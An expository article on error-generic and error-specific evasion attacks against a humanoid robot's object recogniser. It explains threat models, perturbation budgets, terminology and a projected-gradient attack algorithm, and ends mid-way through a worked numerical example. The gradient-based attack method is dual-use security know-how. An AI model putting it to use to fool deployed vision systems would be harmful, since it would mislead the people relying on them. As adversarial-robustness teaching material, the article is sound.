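# Error-generic and error-specific evasion attacks on object recognition in robots

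## How a robot recognises objects, and what an evasion attack is

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong output. For a robot's object recogniser, the input is a camera image and the output is the object's class, chosen from a list the robot knows, such as cup, plate or laundry detergent. A change to the pixels that a person barely notices can make the robot mistake detergent for a cup. An error-generic attack succeeds if the recogniser returns any wrong class, while an error-specific attack succeeds only if it returns a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) set out both attacks for a robot in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* and tried them on the iCub, a humanoid research robot from the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia in Genoa.

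### From camera image to class name

The iCub's recogniser comes from Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching iCub to recognize objects using deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. To begin training, a human teacher holds an object up in front of the robot, turns it around and says its name, while a motion-detection routine follows the object and crops the image around it. The full frame is 320 × 240 pixels and the crop averages about 120 × 120, according to a longer account of the same system by Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015), *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets*. Melis and colleagues used crops of 128 × 128 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image x is a list of 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers.

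Cropping the image around the object improves recognition. On a set of 28 household objects, a classifier trained and tested on whole frames was 50.6% accurate. Accuracy was 73.9% with the 120 × 120 crops and 81.7% with crops made by hand. Background pixels evidently affect the classification, so an attacker who can change them has more ways to cause an error than one who can alter only the object.

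The cropped image then goes through CaffeNet, a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. CaffeNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with around 60 million adjustable parameters. The convolutional layers detect edges first, then local patterns, then parts of objects, and the fully connected layers combine these. The final layer normally scores the image against ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which is little help in telling one of the teacher's cups from another. The iCub system therefore ignores that layer and uses the output of the one before it, fc7. This output is a list of 4,096 numbers called the deep features of the image, written z(x). If the features are good, two views of the same cup are close together in this 4,096-dimensional space and a plate is farther away.

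The last stage is a set of linear classifiers, one for each class the robot knows. The classifier for class k multiplies every deep feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

f_k(x) = w_k · z(x) + b_k

The result is the score of class k, or in the technical literature its discriminant function. The arrangement goes by the name one-versus-all, because training fits the cup classifier to separate cups from everything else without regard to what the other things are. The robot's answer is the class with the highest score:

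c* = arg max_k f_k(x)

Suppose an image scores 0.6 for cup, 0.1 for plate and −0.4 for detergent. The robot picks the class with the highest score, so it answers cup. If all three scores were 1 lower, it would still answer cup, even though every score would be negative, which normally means that the object is not in that class. To cause an error, an attacker must therefore make a wrong class score higher than the true one, either by lowering the true class's score or by raising the wrong one's.

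### Why the robot retrains only the last stage

Training a deep network from scratch takes a very large number of examples and a lot of computing, which the designers judged impractical on a robot. Melis and colleagues also cite the iCub's limited hardware and power supply. But an existing network performs poorly on the robot's images if it is used unchanged. Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2017), in *Are we done with object recognition?*, tested four ImageNet networks on iCub images from 11 categories that also occur in ImageNet, and found accuracy about 50 to 60% lower than on ImageNet's own photographs. When they kept the networks fixed and trained a new classifier on the deep features, accuracy on the iCub images rose to between 70 and 90%. Adjusting the networks themselves to the robot's images, known as fine-tuning, gave about the same accuracy but took more effort.

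A linear last stage is also quick to update. Camoriano, Pasquale and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental Robot Learning of New Objects with Fixed Update Time*, used least squares, which chooses the weights so that the cup score is as close as possible to 1 on cups and 0 on everything else. The solution depends on the training images only through two running sums. Each new image adds a term to both sums, and the robot can then recompute its weights. The time this takes does not grow with the number of images already seen. To add a class, the program appends a column of zeros to one of the sums and continues updating as before.

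A new class starts with few examples, which are outweighed by the many examples of the older classes. In a test with 700 images for each of 27 objects and only 10 of the 28th, the plain method never recognised the 28th object. Camoriano and colleagues then multiplied each class's weights by a factor that grows with the rarity of the class, and the robot recognised the 28th object 49.6% of the time. With 50 images of that object, the plain method recognised it 5.4% of the time and the reweighted method 75.0%.

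In use, the iCub names an object and asks the teacher whether the name is right. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct name, which may be new to the robot, and the program updates the last stage but leaves the underlying network, CaffeNet, unchanged. Anyone can download CaffeNet, so an attacker can obtain the larger part of the recogniser without going near the robot. Only the weights and constants of the last stage are private.

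The recogniser also makes many mistakes when nobody is attacking it. Once it had to tell more than about four objects apart, its designers could no longer count on 90% accuracy per frame, even at a confidence level of 80%. Accuracy improved markedly when the robot watched for up to four seconds and gave the name that came up most often in the last 50 or so frames. An attack that changes the answer in only one frame would be outvoted, so an attack on a robot that uses this method has to keep producing the wrong answer while the object turns and moves.

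### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

The altered image in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term for inputs that stay close to the original by some measure of distance but change the model's prediction to suit the attacker. An evasion attack alters only the input to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attack makes the model itself faulty by altering its training data, for instance when a malicious teacher tells the iCub the wrong names for objects.

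In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's architecture, its trained parameters and the data used to train it. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of a score, which is how much the score would rise or fall if each of the 49,152 values in the image changed slightly, and then change all the values in the most damaging direction. Melis and colleagues attacked the iCub this way, computing gradients back through both the last stage and the network. Few real attackers would know this much, but NIST explains that assuming they do tests a system against the worst case.

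In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals and works from its outputs or from a substitute. To build a substitute, the attacker collects data similar to the model's training data, submits them to the model where possible, records the outputs, and trains a new model on those outputs. Adversarial examples made against the substitute often work on the original too, which researchers call transfer. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, argue that no attacker starts with zero knowledge. Someone attacking an object recogniser knows at least that it recognises objects and takes pixels as input, and can guess fairly well what kind of pictures it was trained on.

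Many attacks fall between white-box and black-box, and these are usually called gray-box. An attack on the iCub would be gray-box if the attacker had downloaded CaffeNet but had never seen the teacher's images. The attacker could photograph similar cups and detergents, train a last stage on the deep features, and use the result as the substitute.

### How to measure the size of a change

Any image will fool a recogniser if the attacker may replace it entirely, so an attack needs a limit. The limit is the perturbation budget, d_max, the largest distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. Three measures of distance are common. Take an image of just three grey pixels with the values (100, 100, 100), and two ways of altering it:

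| Distance | How to compute it | Altered to (102, 101, 98) | Altered to (103, 100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | √9 = 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the sizes of the changes | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | size of the largest single change | 2 | 3 |

The two alterations are equally large in ℓ2 distance. The second is smaller in ℓ1 distance because it changes only one pixel, while the first is smaller in ℓ∞ distance because it spreads the change out. The choice of distance therefore affects how an attacker alters the image. Under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, an attacker tends to shift all the pixels a little, which looks like a slight blur. An ℓ1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which Biggio and Roli compare to salt-and-pepper noise.

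Melis and colleagues mostly used the ℓ2 distance, which can be large even when each individual change is small. If every one of the 49,152 numbers in an iCub image changes by one level out of 255, the ℓ2 distance is √49,152, or about 222. Changing one colour value in one pixel by 222 levels gives the same distance. The ℓ2 distance is convenient as a limit in calculations, but it is only a rough guide to what a person would see, and it is not comparable between images of different sizes.

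### Where evasion attacks came from

The first evasion attacks targeted spam filters. Spammers slipped innocent words into their messages and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game between a filter and an adversary, in which every change to a message carries a penalty. The adversary looks for the set of changes with the smallest total penalty that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Each side knows the penalties the other faces, and the adversary also knows the filter, so this would now be called a white-box attack. Biggio and Roli date the field of adversarial machine learning from this work.

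The filters of that period were mostly linear, and a fairly obvious way to beat a linear filter is to change the words that carry the most weight. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported in 2013 that their strongest attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and they attributed this to the nonlinearity. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper from the same year that went online later, showed that an attacker can evade nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks with little difficulty by following the gradient of the score. Šrndić and Laskov were among its co-authors. Their earlier attack had been too weak to test the defence, a mistake that recurs in this field.

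The 2013 paper also addressed a problem that arises again with the iCub. Following the gradient can move a sample into regions with no training data, where the classifier's scores are unreliable. Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that draws the altered sample towards regions where genuine samples of the other class are common.

Research on evasion attacks reached deep networks in 2014, through a group led by Christian Szegedy that was not studying security. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what a network had learned, so it looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. The group expected the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but the changes were almost imperceptible.

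A spam filter has only two classes, so a spam message that it misclassifies can only be labelled legitimate. Causing any error is therefore the same goal as causing a particular error. The two goals differ when there are three or more classes, and Melis and colleagues developed their two attacks by extending the 2013 method from two classes to many.

### How present robots differ

The iCub of 2015 is simple by current standards. By 2017, Pasquale and colleagues were using depth measurements instead of motion to find the object in the frame, because the crops were steadier. *iCub Knows Where You Look* (2022) describes an iCub that learns a detector, a model that both locates and names the objects in an image. The robot uses its teacher's gaze to work out which hand holds the object in question. It still uses the older design to recognise its teacher's face, passing deep features to a support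 vector machine. Some newer robots don't use class names, because a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. For these robots, a wrong output has to be redefined.

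## What "error-generic" and "error-specific" mean

Both goals are conditions on the recogniser's answer. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered image, y the true class of the object, and c*(x′) the class the robot names when it receives x′. An error-generic attack succeeds if the robot names any class except the true one:

c*(x′) ≠ y

An error-specific attack has a target class t, which is different from y, and succeeds only if the robot names that class:

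c*(x′) = t

In both cases the altered image must stay within the perturbation budget, d_max. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, states the two goals in the same way.

The earlier picture of a cup scores 0.6 for cup, 0.1 for plate and −0.4 for detergent. If an attacker alters it so that the scores become 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the robot answers plate. An error-generic attack has then succeeded, and so has an error-specific attack with plate as its target. An error-specific attack aimed at detergent has failed, even though the detergent score rose and the robot is wrong. Every error-specific success is also an error-generic success, but the reverse does not hold.

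Adding classes gives an error-generic attacker more acceptable wrong answers, but an error-specific attacker still has only one. Melis and colleagues tested the iCub on sets of 28 and seven objects. An error-generic attacker could accept any of 27 wrong answers with the larger set and any of six with the smaller.

Both conditions assume that the true class stays the same. If an attacker repainted a picture of a cup until it showed a plate, "plate" would be the correct answer, not an error. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers limit the size of the change for this reason, assuming that a small change doesn't alter the true class. The problem hardly arises when the attacker alters a physical object, because a detergent bottle with a sticker on it is still a detergent bottle.

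### Why the distinction needs three classes

Early frameworks for describing attacks dealt with two-class systems such as spam filters. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017; first published in a journal in 2014) described an attacker's goal by the kind of harm intended and by how many inputs the attacker wanted to fail. They did not need to specify which wrong answer the attacker wanted, because with only two classes, legitimate and malicious, each input has only one possible wrong answer.

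In August 2017, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, extended this kind of framework to problems with more classes. They pointed out that misclassifying a sample then "does not have a unique meaning", since more than one class is wrong. To remove the ambiguity, they introduced error specificity, which is "specific" if the attacker wants one particular class and "generic" if any wrong class will do. They worked out the details only for poisoning attacks but noted that the extension also holds for evasion attacks. Melis and colleagues had posted their iCub paper slightly earlier that month, using the names error-generic and error-specific evasion. Ambra Demontis, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli co-authored both papers.

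An error-specific goal can also cover many inputs, in which case the attacker needs a desired label for each one. Muñoz-González and colleagues represent these as a copy of a labelled data set with the labels replaced by the attacker's choices, some of which may match the true labels. For example, an attacker might want a robot to call detergent a cup but name everything else correctly, so that nobody notices a fault.

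### Which inputs the attacker wants to fail

Error specificity is about whether the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. It is separate from attack specificity, which is about whether the attacker wants errors on a few particular inputs or on any input at all. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues call an attack "targeted" if it concentrates on one input or a small set, and "indiscriminate" if it covers a very broad class of inputs. They describe a continuous spectrum between the two.

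Two of their own attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its user's mail, show that the two properties are independent. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails containing a huge list of words. Once the filter trains on these emails as spam, it gives every listed word a higher spam score and starts to mistake all kinds of legitimate mail for spam. In the focused attack, the attacker guesses the words of one legitimate email and sends only those, so that the filter blocks that email when it arrives. Both attacks cause the same error, treating legitimate mail as spam, and differ only in how much mail they affect.

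For a robot with three or more classes, the two properties give four combinations:

| | Error-generic: any wrong class will do | Error-specific: only the target class will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Particular inputs** | The attacker alters one detergent bottle so that the robot calls it anything but detergent. | The attacker alters one detergent bottle so that the robot calls it a cup. |
| **Any input** | The attacker adds a pattern to every camera image so that the robot misnames whatever it sees. | The attacker adds a pattern to every camera image so that the robot calls everything a cup. |

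Melis and colleagues produced an example of the top right combination by altering an image of a laundry detergent so that the iCub's recogniser classified it as a cup. An example of the bottom left combination is universal perturbations, a technique from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that NIST describes. The attacker uses a sample of images to compute one small pattern that causes errors on most other images too.

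Many experiments are hard to place in either row. The researchers compute a separate change for each test image and report the average result. That average shows how often the attack works, but not which images a real attacker would care about.

### What kind of harm the attack does

The third part of the attacker's goal is the security violation, meaning the kind of harm the attack does to the system. Violations are usually divided into integrity, availability and privacy. NIST defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the outputs the attacker wants. An availability violation disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system, and a privacy violation leaks information about the model or its training data.

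If a robot takes one doctored detergent bottle for a cup and otherwise works normally, the attacker has violated its integrity. If it misnames so many objects that its owner switches it off, the attacker has violated its availability. An attacker who submits pictures to find out whether a certain photograph was in the training data is violating privacy. Error specificity does not apply to this last attack, because it doesn't require the robot to make an error.

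Sources define integrity and availability attacks differently. Huang and colleagues, writing about spam filters and intrusion detectors, define an integrity attack as one that gets harmful inputs classified as normal. An object recogniser has no harmful class, since a cup is no more dangerous than a plate, so NIST's broader definition suits robots better. NIST lists evasion attacks under integrity, but under Huang and colleagues' definition of availability, an evasion attack that caused enough errors to make the recogniser unusable would count as an availability attack.

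The error-generic and error-specific categories only partly match availability and integrity attacks, respectively. Muñoz-González and colleagues class their error-generic poisoning attack as an availability attack, but their error-specific attack can violate either integrity or availability, depending on which errors the attacker wants. An error-generic evasion attack on a single bottle does not disrupt the rest of the robot's work.

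### Why "targeted" has two meanings

Most papers now call error-specific attacks "targeted" and error-generic attacks "untargeted". But by 2011 "targeted" already described attacks on particular inputs. The 2014 framework also used it this way, with the example of getting a single spam email past a filter.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, applied the word to the error instead. They distinguished four goals:

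- Confidence reduction makes the model less certain of its answer.
- Misclassification changes the answer to any class other than the original one.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input that the model assigns to a chosen class.
- Source/target misclassification alters a particular existing input so that the model assigns it to a chosen class.

An error-specific attack on the iCub starts from a picture of a real object, so it matches source/target misclassification. Targeted misclassification also covers pictures that show no object. Papernot and colleagues mention noise images, made by Nguyen and colleagues, that a network labelled as a television with high confidence. Such an image has no true class, so the error-generic condition is undefined for it. Confidence reduction satisfies neither condition if the predicted class stays the same. For example, if a cup's score falls from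 0.6 to 0.3 but no other class scores higher, the robot still classifies it as a cup.

Melis and colleagues, Muñoz-González and colleagues, and Biggio and Roli all explain in footnotes that they avoid this use of "targeted" because it could be confused with the older one. In their terms, an attack can be both targeted and error-generic, as in the top left of the table. In the newer vocabulary, the same attack is "untargeted", even though the attacker has singled out one bottle.

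Some later work still uses the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", including the survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But Carlini and colleagues use "targeted" to describe the error, as does *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision. Guo and colleagues also apply the word to models that do more than name objects. A targeted attack on a segmentation model, which outlines the objects in an image, might give an outline a particular wrong shape. The newer meaning of "targeted" probably became more common partly because image researchers usually compute each change for a single image, so they seldom need a word for which inputs the attack covers.

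NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the institute's taxonomy, uses "targeted" in both senses, depending on the type of attack. For evasion attacks, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses which incorrect class the model predicts, and "untargeted" means that any incorrect class will do. For poisoning attacks, "targeted" means that the attack changes the model's predictions on a small number of chosen samples.

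NIST is also inconsistent about how broad evasion is. Its introduction to evasion defines the attacker's goal as changing a sample's class to one the attacker chooses, which taken literally covers only error-specific attacks. Its glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that causes misclassification or misbehaviour, which covers both kinds.

### Dodging and impersonation

The most familiar examples of the two goals come from face recognition, where they are called dodging and impersonation. Melis and colleagues illustrate error-generic evasion with a known terrorist who wants to get past a video surveillance system and does not care who it identifies them as. Their example of error-specific evasion is an attacker who wants to pass as a particular user. NIST describes work by Sharif and colleagues, who printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either evade a face recognition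 system or impersonate someone else.

Dodging does not fit the error-generic condition perfectly, because the terrorist wants an answer that raises no alarm. If the system mistakes the terrorist for another wanted person, the wrong answer meets the condition but still sets off the alarm.

Impersonation fits its condition better, because usually only one identity is useful to the attacker. According to NIST, ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or showed pictures and videos of others to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Someone claiming benefits in another person's name gains nothing if the system recognises a third person.

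### Hard cases

If the teacher has taught the iCub only two classes, cup and detergent, the error-generic and error-specific conditions are identical, and any successful attack meets both goals. The attacker can still choose the direction of the error by choosing which object to alter. The direction can matter a great deal in malware detection, for example, where Carlini and colleagues note that defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

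If the robot calls a cup a plate in an unaltered image, the error-generic condition already holds, but no attack has succeeded, because an evasion attack is a change that causes a wrong output. Such errors are common on the iCub. In its designers' test with 28 objects, the robot misclassified about a quarter of the automatically cropped images. An error-specific attack on a misclassified image can still succeed. If the attacker wants "detergent" and the alteration changes the robot's answer from "plate" to "detergent", the attack has produced the target class. It would not count as a success if the robot had answered "detergent" from the start.

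Papers differ on how to treat images that the model misclassifies before any attack. Carlini and colleagues report that many papers require the model to classify the original image correctly, while some count any altered image that changes the model's answer. Under the looser rule, an attack that changed the wrong answer "plate" to the right answer "cup" would count as a success. Melis and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting accuracy at every perturbation budget, starting from zero, so the first value reflects the errors the model makes without an attack.

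An attacker who wants a robot to put detergent away with the crockery would accept either cup or plate as the predicted class, a goal that falls between error-generic and error-specific. Let S be the set of wrong classes the attacker would accept, so that the attack succeeds if c*(x′) is in S. The attack is error-generic if S contains every class except the true one, and error-specific if S contains only one class. Error specificity is therefore a matter of degree, as Huang and colleagues say of attack specificity, although Muñoz-González and colleagues give error specificity only two values.

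These definitions affect how to read the iCub results, because the 28 objects are seven kinds of object with four examples of each, such as cup1 to cup4. If an attacker wants the robot to classify detergent3 as cup3 and it classifies it as cup1, the error-specific attack has failed by the strict definition, although it would have succeeded for an attacker who wanted any cup. If the robot classifies detergent3 as detergent1, an error-generic attack has succeeded by definition, but the robot has still identified the object as detergent. Results on the seven-object set are easier to interpret because every error there confuses two different kinds of object.

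Some recognisers can answer "unknown" when no class scores high enough. By the definitions above, neither attack has then succeeded, because "unknown" is neither the target class nor a wrong class from the robot's list. Melis and colleagues also count "unknown" as the correct answer to an altered image, because the iCub can then ask its teacher what the object is. They count it as a mistake when the image is unaltered and the object is known.

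Other systems need a different rule. SpamBayes can mark an email "unsure", so Huang and colleagues counted both the legitimate emails marked as spam and those marked as either spam or unsure. The recipient can still find an unsure email, but may not see it in time. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples. The detector had not let them through as safe, but each one took up an analyst's time.

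Someone trying to evade a surveillance system may want it to answer "unknown", since the system raises no alarm for a stranger. In that setting, "unknown" has to count as one of the wrong classes, and an error-generic attack that produces it has succeeded. An attacker could also make a robot's recogniser answer "unknown" to everything. Neither evasion condition would hold for any image, but this would be an availability violation because the robot could no longer do its job without its teacher.

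## The two attacks as optimisation problems

An attacker can use the conditions c*(x′) ≠ y and c*(x′) = t to check whether an altered image works, but not to work out how to improve one that doesn't, because most small changes to the pixels leave the robot's answer the same. Almost every change does alter the scores slightly, so Melis and colleagues replaced both conditions with one number computed from the scores, which an error-generic attacker minimises and an error-specific attacker maximises.

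### The margin objective

The number is the margin objective, which is the score of one selected class k minus the highest score among all the other classes:

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max_{l ≠ k} f_l(x)

Ω is positive when the robot's answer is class k and negative when the answer is any other class. The two attacks select different classes:

- **Error-generic:** k is the true class y. The attacker minimises Ω(x′), and the attack succeeds if Ω falls below zero.
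- **Error-specific:** k is the target class t. The attacker maximises Ω(x′), and the attack succeeds if Ω rises above zero.

The earlier picture of a cup scores 0.6 for cup, 0.1 for plate and −0.4 for detergent. For an error-generic attack, Ω starts at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For an error-specific attack aimed at detergent, it starts at −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0. When the attacker changes the scores to 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, the error-generic Ω falls to −0.1, so that attack succeeds. The error-specific Ω rises to −0.1 − 0.3 = −0.4, but that attack still fails. Detergent now has to outscore plate instead of cup, because plate has the higher score of the two.

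Biggio and Roli formulate the same two attacks with the sign of Ω reversed. Their Ω is the highest competing score minus the score of class k, so the error-generic attacker maximises Ω and the error-specific attacker maximises −Ω.

Both attackers continue after Ω crosses zero, using the whole budget to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. A minimum-perturbation attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Biggio and colleagues justified using the whole budget in their two-class version of the attack, because a slight change to the classifier's threshold can easily stop a sample that only just crosses the boundary.

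### The budget and the pixel bounds

With the limits on the altered image added, the full error-generic problem is:

minimise Ω(x′)
subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max
and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The error-specific problem has the same two limits, but it maximises the objective instead of minimising it, and k is the target class. The first limit is the perturbation budget. The second gives each value in the image its own lower and upper bound, normally 0 and 255.

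The bounds can also confine the attack to one part of the image. If the attacker sets both bounds of a value to its original value, that value cannot change. To alter only a 40 × 40 pixel square on a detergent bottle, the attacker leaves the bounds of the square's 4,800 values at 0 and 255 and fixes the other 44,352. Melis and colleagues point out that this matters for attacks on physical objects, since someone who puts a sticker on a bottle cannot control the background.

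The problem allows fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner ignored this restriction during the search for an adversarial example and rounded the result afterwards. Rounding makes the attack slightly worse, and where that mattered they searched the nearby whole-number images for a better one. Rounding could do more harm to an attack with a small budget. An ℓ2 budget of 100, spread evenly over the 49,152 values of an iCub image, changes each value by only 0.45, so rounding would undo all the changes.

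### The algorithm

Melis and colleagues solve both problems with the same algorithm. It takes the original image x, a step size η, a small stopping threshold ε, and a sign r, which is −1 for an error-generic attack and +1 for an error-specific one.

1. Set x′ equal to the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient ∇Ω(x′).
3. Move to x′ + rη∇Ω(x′). With r = +1 this is a step in the direction in which Ω rises fastest, and with r = −1 a step in the opposite direction.
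4. If the new image breaks the budget or the pixel bounds, replace it with the nearest image that respects both. This operation is a projection, written Π.
5. Compare Ω before and after the step. If it changed by more than ε, go back to line 2. Otherwise, return x′.

In most papers this method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), even when it maximises the objective. The projection is easy to compute for each limit separately. If the ℓ2 distance from the original is 3 and the budget is 2, multiplying every change by 2/3 reduces the distance to 2. For the pixel bounds, any value above 255 becomes 255 and any value below 0 becomes 0. Scaling the changes and then clipping the values always gives a permitted image, because clipping can only bring a value closer to the original. The result is not always the nearest permitted image.

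The algorithm stops when Ω stops changing, without checking how the robot classifies the image. The attacker then looks at the sign of Ω to see whether the attack worked. If it failed, the algorithm may have missed a successful image within the budget.

### Where the gradient comes from

The gradient of Ω is the gradient of class k's score minus the gradient of the strongest competitor's score. Each step therefore depends on only two classes, although the strongest competitor may change between steps. If two competitors tie for the highest score, the attacker can use either one to compute the gradient.

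The pixels affect a score only through the deep features z, so the chain rule splits its gradient into two factors:

∇f_k(x) = (∂f_k/∂z) · (∂z/∂x)

The first factor describes how the score changes with each of the 4,096 deep features, and it depends only on the last stage. If that stage is linear, this factor is the list of weights, w_k. The second factor describes how each deep feature changes with each of the 49,152 values in the image, and it depends only on CaffeNet. It has about 201 million entries, but the attacker never needs to write them out. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients when a network is trained, can start from the difference between the two classes' weights and work backwards through the network to the pixels in one pass.

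Melis and colleagues also attacked a last stage with curved boundaries, a support vector machine with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Its score for a class is a sum over training images, in which each image counts for more the closer its deep features z_i are to those of the new image:

f_k(z) = Σ_i a_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²) + b_k

The coefficient a_i is positive for training images of class k, negative for training images of other classes, and zero for images that the classifier does not use. The constant γ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. Biggio and colleagues had already worked out the gradient for two classes, and the same formula applies to each class here. Training image i contributes −2γ a_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²)(z − z_i) to the gradient. An attacker who follows the gradient upwards therefore moves the deep features towards training images of class k and away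 from the others. Far from all training data, every contribution is close to zero, so the gradient is of little use to the attacker.

Some classifiers have no useful gradient. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its output is constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one. The attacker can instead run the algorithm on a differentiable substitute, as in a black-box attack. On the iCub, only the last stage would need a substitute, because CaffeNet is differentiable. But Ω then measures success against the substitute, and the real classifier may still give the right answer. Biggio and Roli also mention more complex attacks that work on trees directly.

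### Why the nearest boundary decides one attack but not the other

The difference between the two problems is easiest to see when every score is a linear function of the input, f_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k. The iCub's scores are linear in the deep features, though not in the pixels. When scores are linear, the points where two classes score equally form a straight line if the input has two values and a hyperplane if it has more. This boundary divides the input space into two half-spaces, and each class has the higher score in one of them.

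For an error-generic attack, it is enough for any one wrong class to beat the true class. The successful inputs therefore form a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong class, and the shortest way to an error is the shortest way to any of their boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe the same thing from the inside: the inputs that keep the true class form a convex polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and the attacker leaves through the nearest face. The distance from x to the boundary between the true class y and a wrong class l is:

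|f_y(x) − f_l(x)| / ‖w_y − w_l‖

The numerator is the score gap the attacker has to close, and the denominator is how fast the gap closes when the attacker moves straight towards the boundary. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) concludes from this that the wrong class with the highest score is not always the nearest. A class far behind in score may be easier to reach if its gap closes quickly.

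An error-specific attack must make the target class score higher than every other class. The inputs that achieve this form an intersection of half-spaces. With the iCub's 28 objects, there are 27 half-spaces, one for each other class. The intersection is at least as far from the original input as the farthest half-space, and it may be farther. It may also be empty, in which case no input makes the robot choose the target class.

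Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) use this structure in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. To find the smallest error-generic change, they solve a separate problem for each wrong class, with a single condition on the scores, and keep the smallest answer. The error-specific version is one problem that contains all the conditions. Their method also applies to many deep networks, because a network built from common components such as rectified linear units is exactly linear within each of many small regions. Rectified linear units replace negative numbers with zero. Solving the problem in every region would give the exact answer, but there are too many regions, so they search a sample.

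Melis and colleagues illustrate the geometry with three classes of coloured points separated by curved boundaries. Both attacks start from the same blue point. The error-specific attack moves towards its target, the green class, while the error-generic attack moves towards the red class, which is closer.

### A worked example

Take a recogniser with three classes and an input of only two values, x1 and x2, with no pixel bounds:

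f_cup = 3 − x1
f_plate = x1 + 1
f_detergent = x2

The original input is (0, 0), where the scores are 3, 1 and 0, so the answer is cup. Distances are ℓ2 distances.

The cup and plate scores are equal when 3 − x1 = x1 + 1, which gives the vertical line x1 = 1, at distance 1 from the input. The cup and detergent scores are equal on the line x1 + x2 = 3, at distance 3/√2 ≈ 2.12. Plate is therefore the nearest error.

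With a budget of 2, the error-generic attacker minimises Ω = f_cup − max(f_plate, f_detergent). Plate initially scores higher than detergent, so Ω = 2 − 2x1 and its gradient is (−2, 0). With a step size of 0.4, the first two steps lead to (0.8, 0) and (1.6, 0). The third would reach (2.4, 0), which exceeds the budget, so the projection moves it back to (2, 0). A fourth step ends at the same point, so the algorithm stops. The final scores are 1 for cup, 3 for plate and 0 for detergent, so the robot classifies the object as plate with Ω = −2. The smallest successful attack would have stopped just past (1, 0), where plate narrowly beats cup.

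Now suppose the attacker wants detergent. The nearest point on the cup–detergent boundary is (1.5, 1.5), but plate scores 2.5 there, against 1.5 for the other two. An attacker who considered only cup and detergent would produce a plate. Detergent has to satisfy two conditions:

- To beat cup, x1 + x2 must be greater than 3.
- To beat plate, x2 − x1 must be greater than 1.

The nearest point where detergent ties for the highest score is (1, 2), where all three classes score 2. Its distance from the start is √5 ≈ 2.24, which is more than the distance to either boundary alone. The error-specific attack is therefore impossible with a budget of 2. The best point the attacker can reach is about (1, 1.73), where Ω ≈ −0.27.

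With a budget of 2.5 the attack is possible, but the attacker has to change direction on the way. At the start, the strongest competitor is cup, so Ω = f_detergent − f_cup = x1 + x2 − 3. Its gradient is (1, 1), which points diagonally up and to the right. Moving right lowers cup's score but raises plate's, and beyond x1 = 1 plate is the stronger of the two. Ω is then f_detergent − f_plate = x2 − x1 − 1, with gradient (−1, 1). The gradient has turned by 90 degrees and now points up and to the left. With a step size of 0.4, the algorithm goes through these points:

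| Step | Position | Cup | Plate | Detergent | Ω | Robot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | cup |
| 1 | (0.40, 0.40) | 2.60 | 1.40 | 0.40 | −2.20 | cup |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.80) | 2.20 | 1.80 | 0.80 | −1.40 | cup |
| 3 | (1.20, 1.20) | 1.80 | 2.20 | 1.20 | −1.00 | plate |
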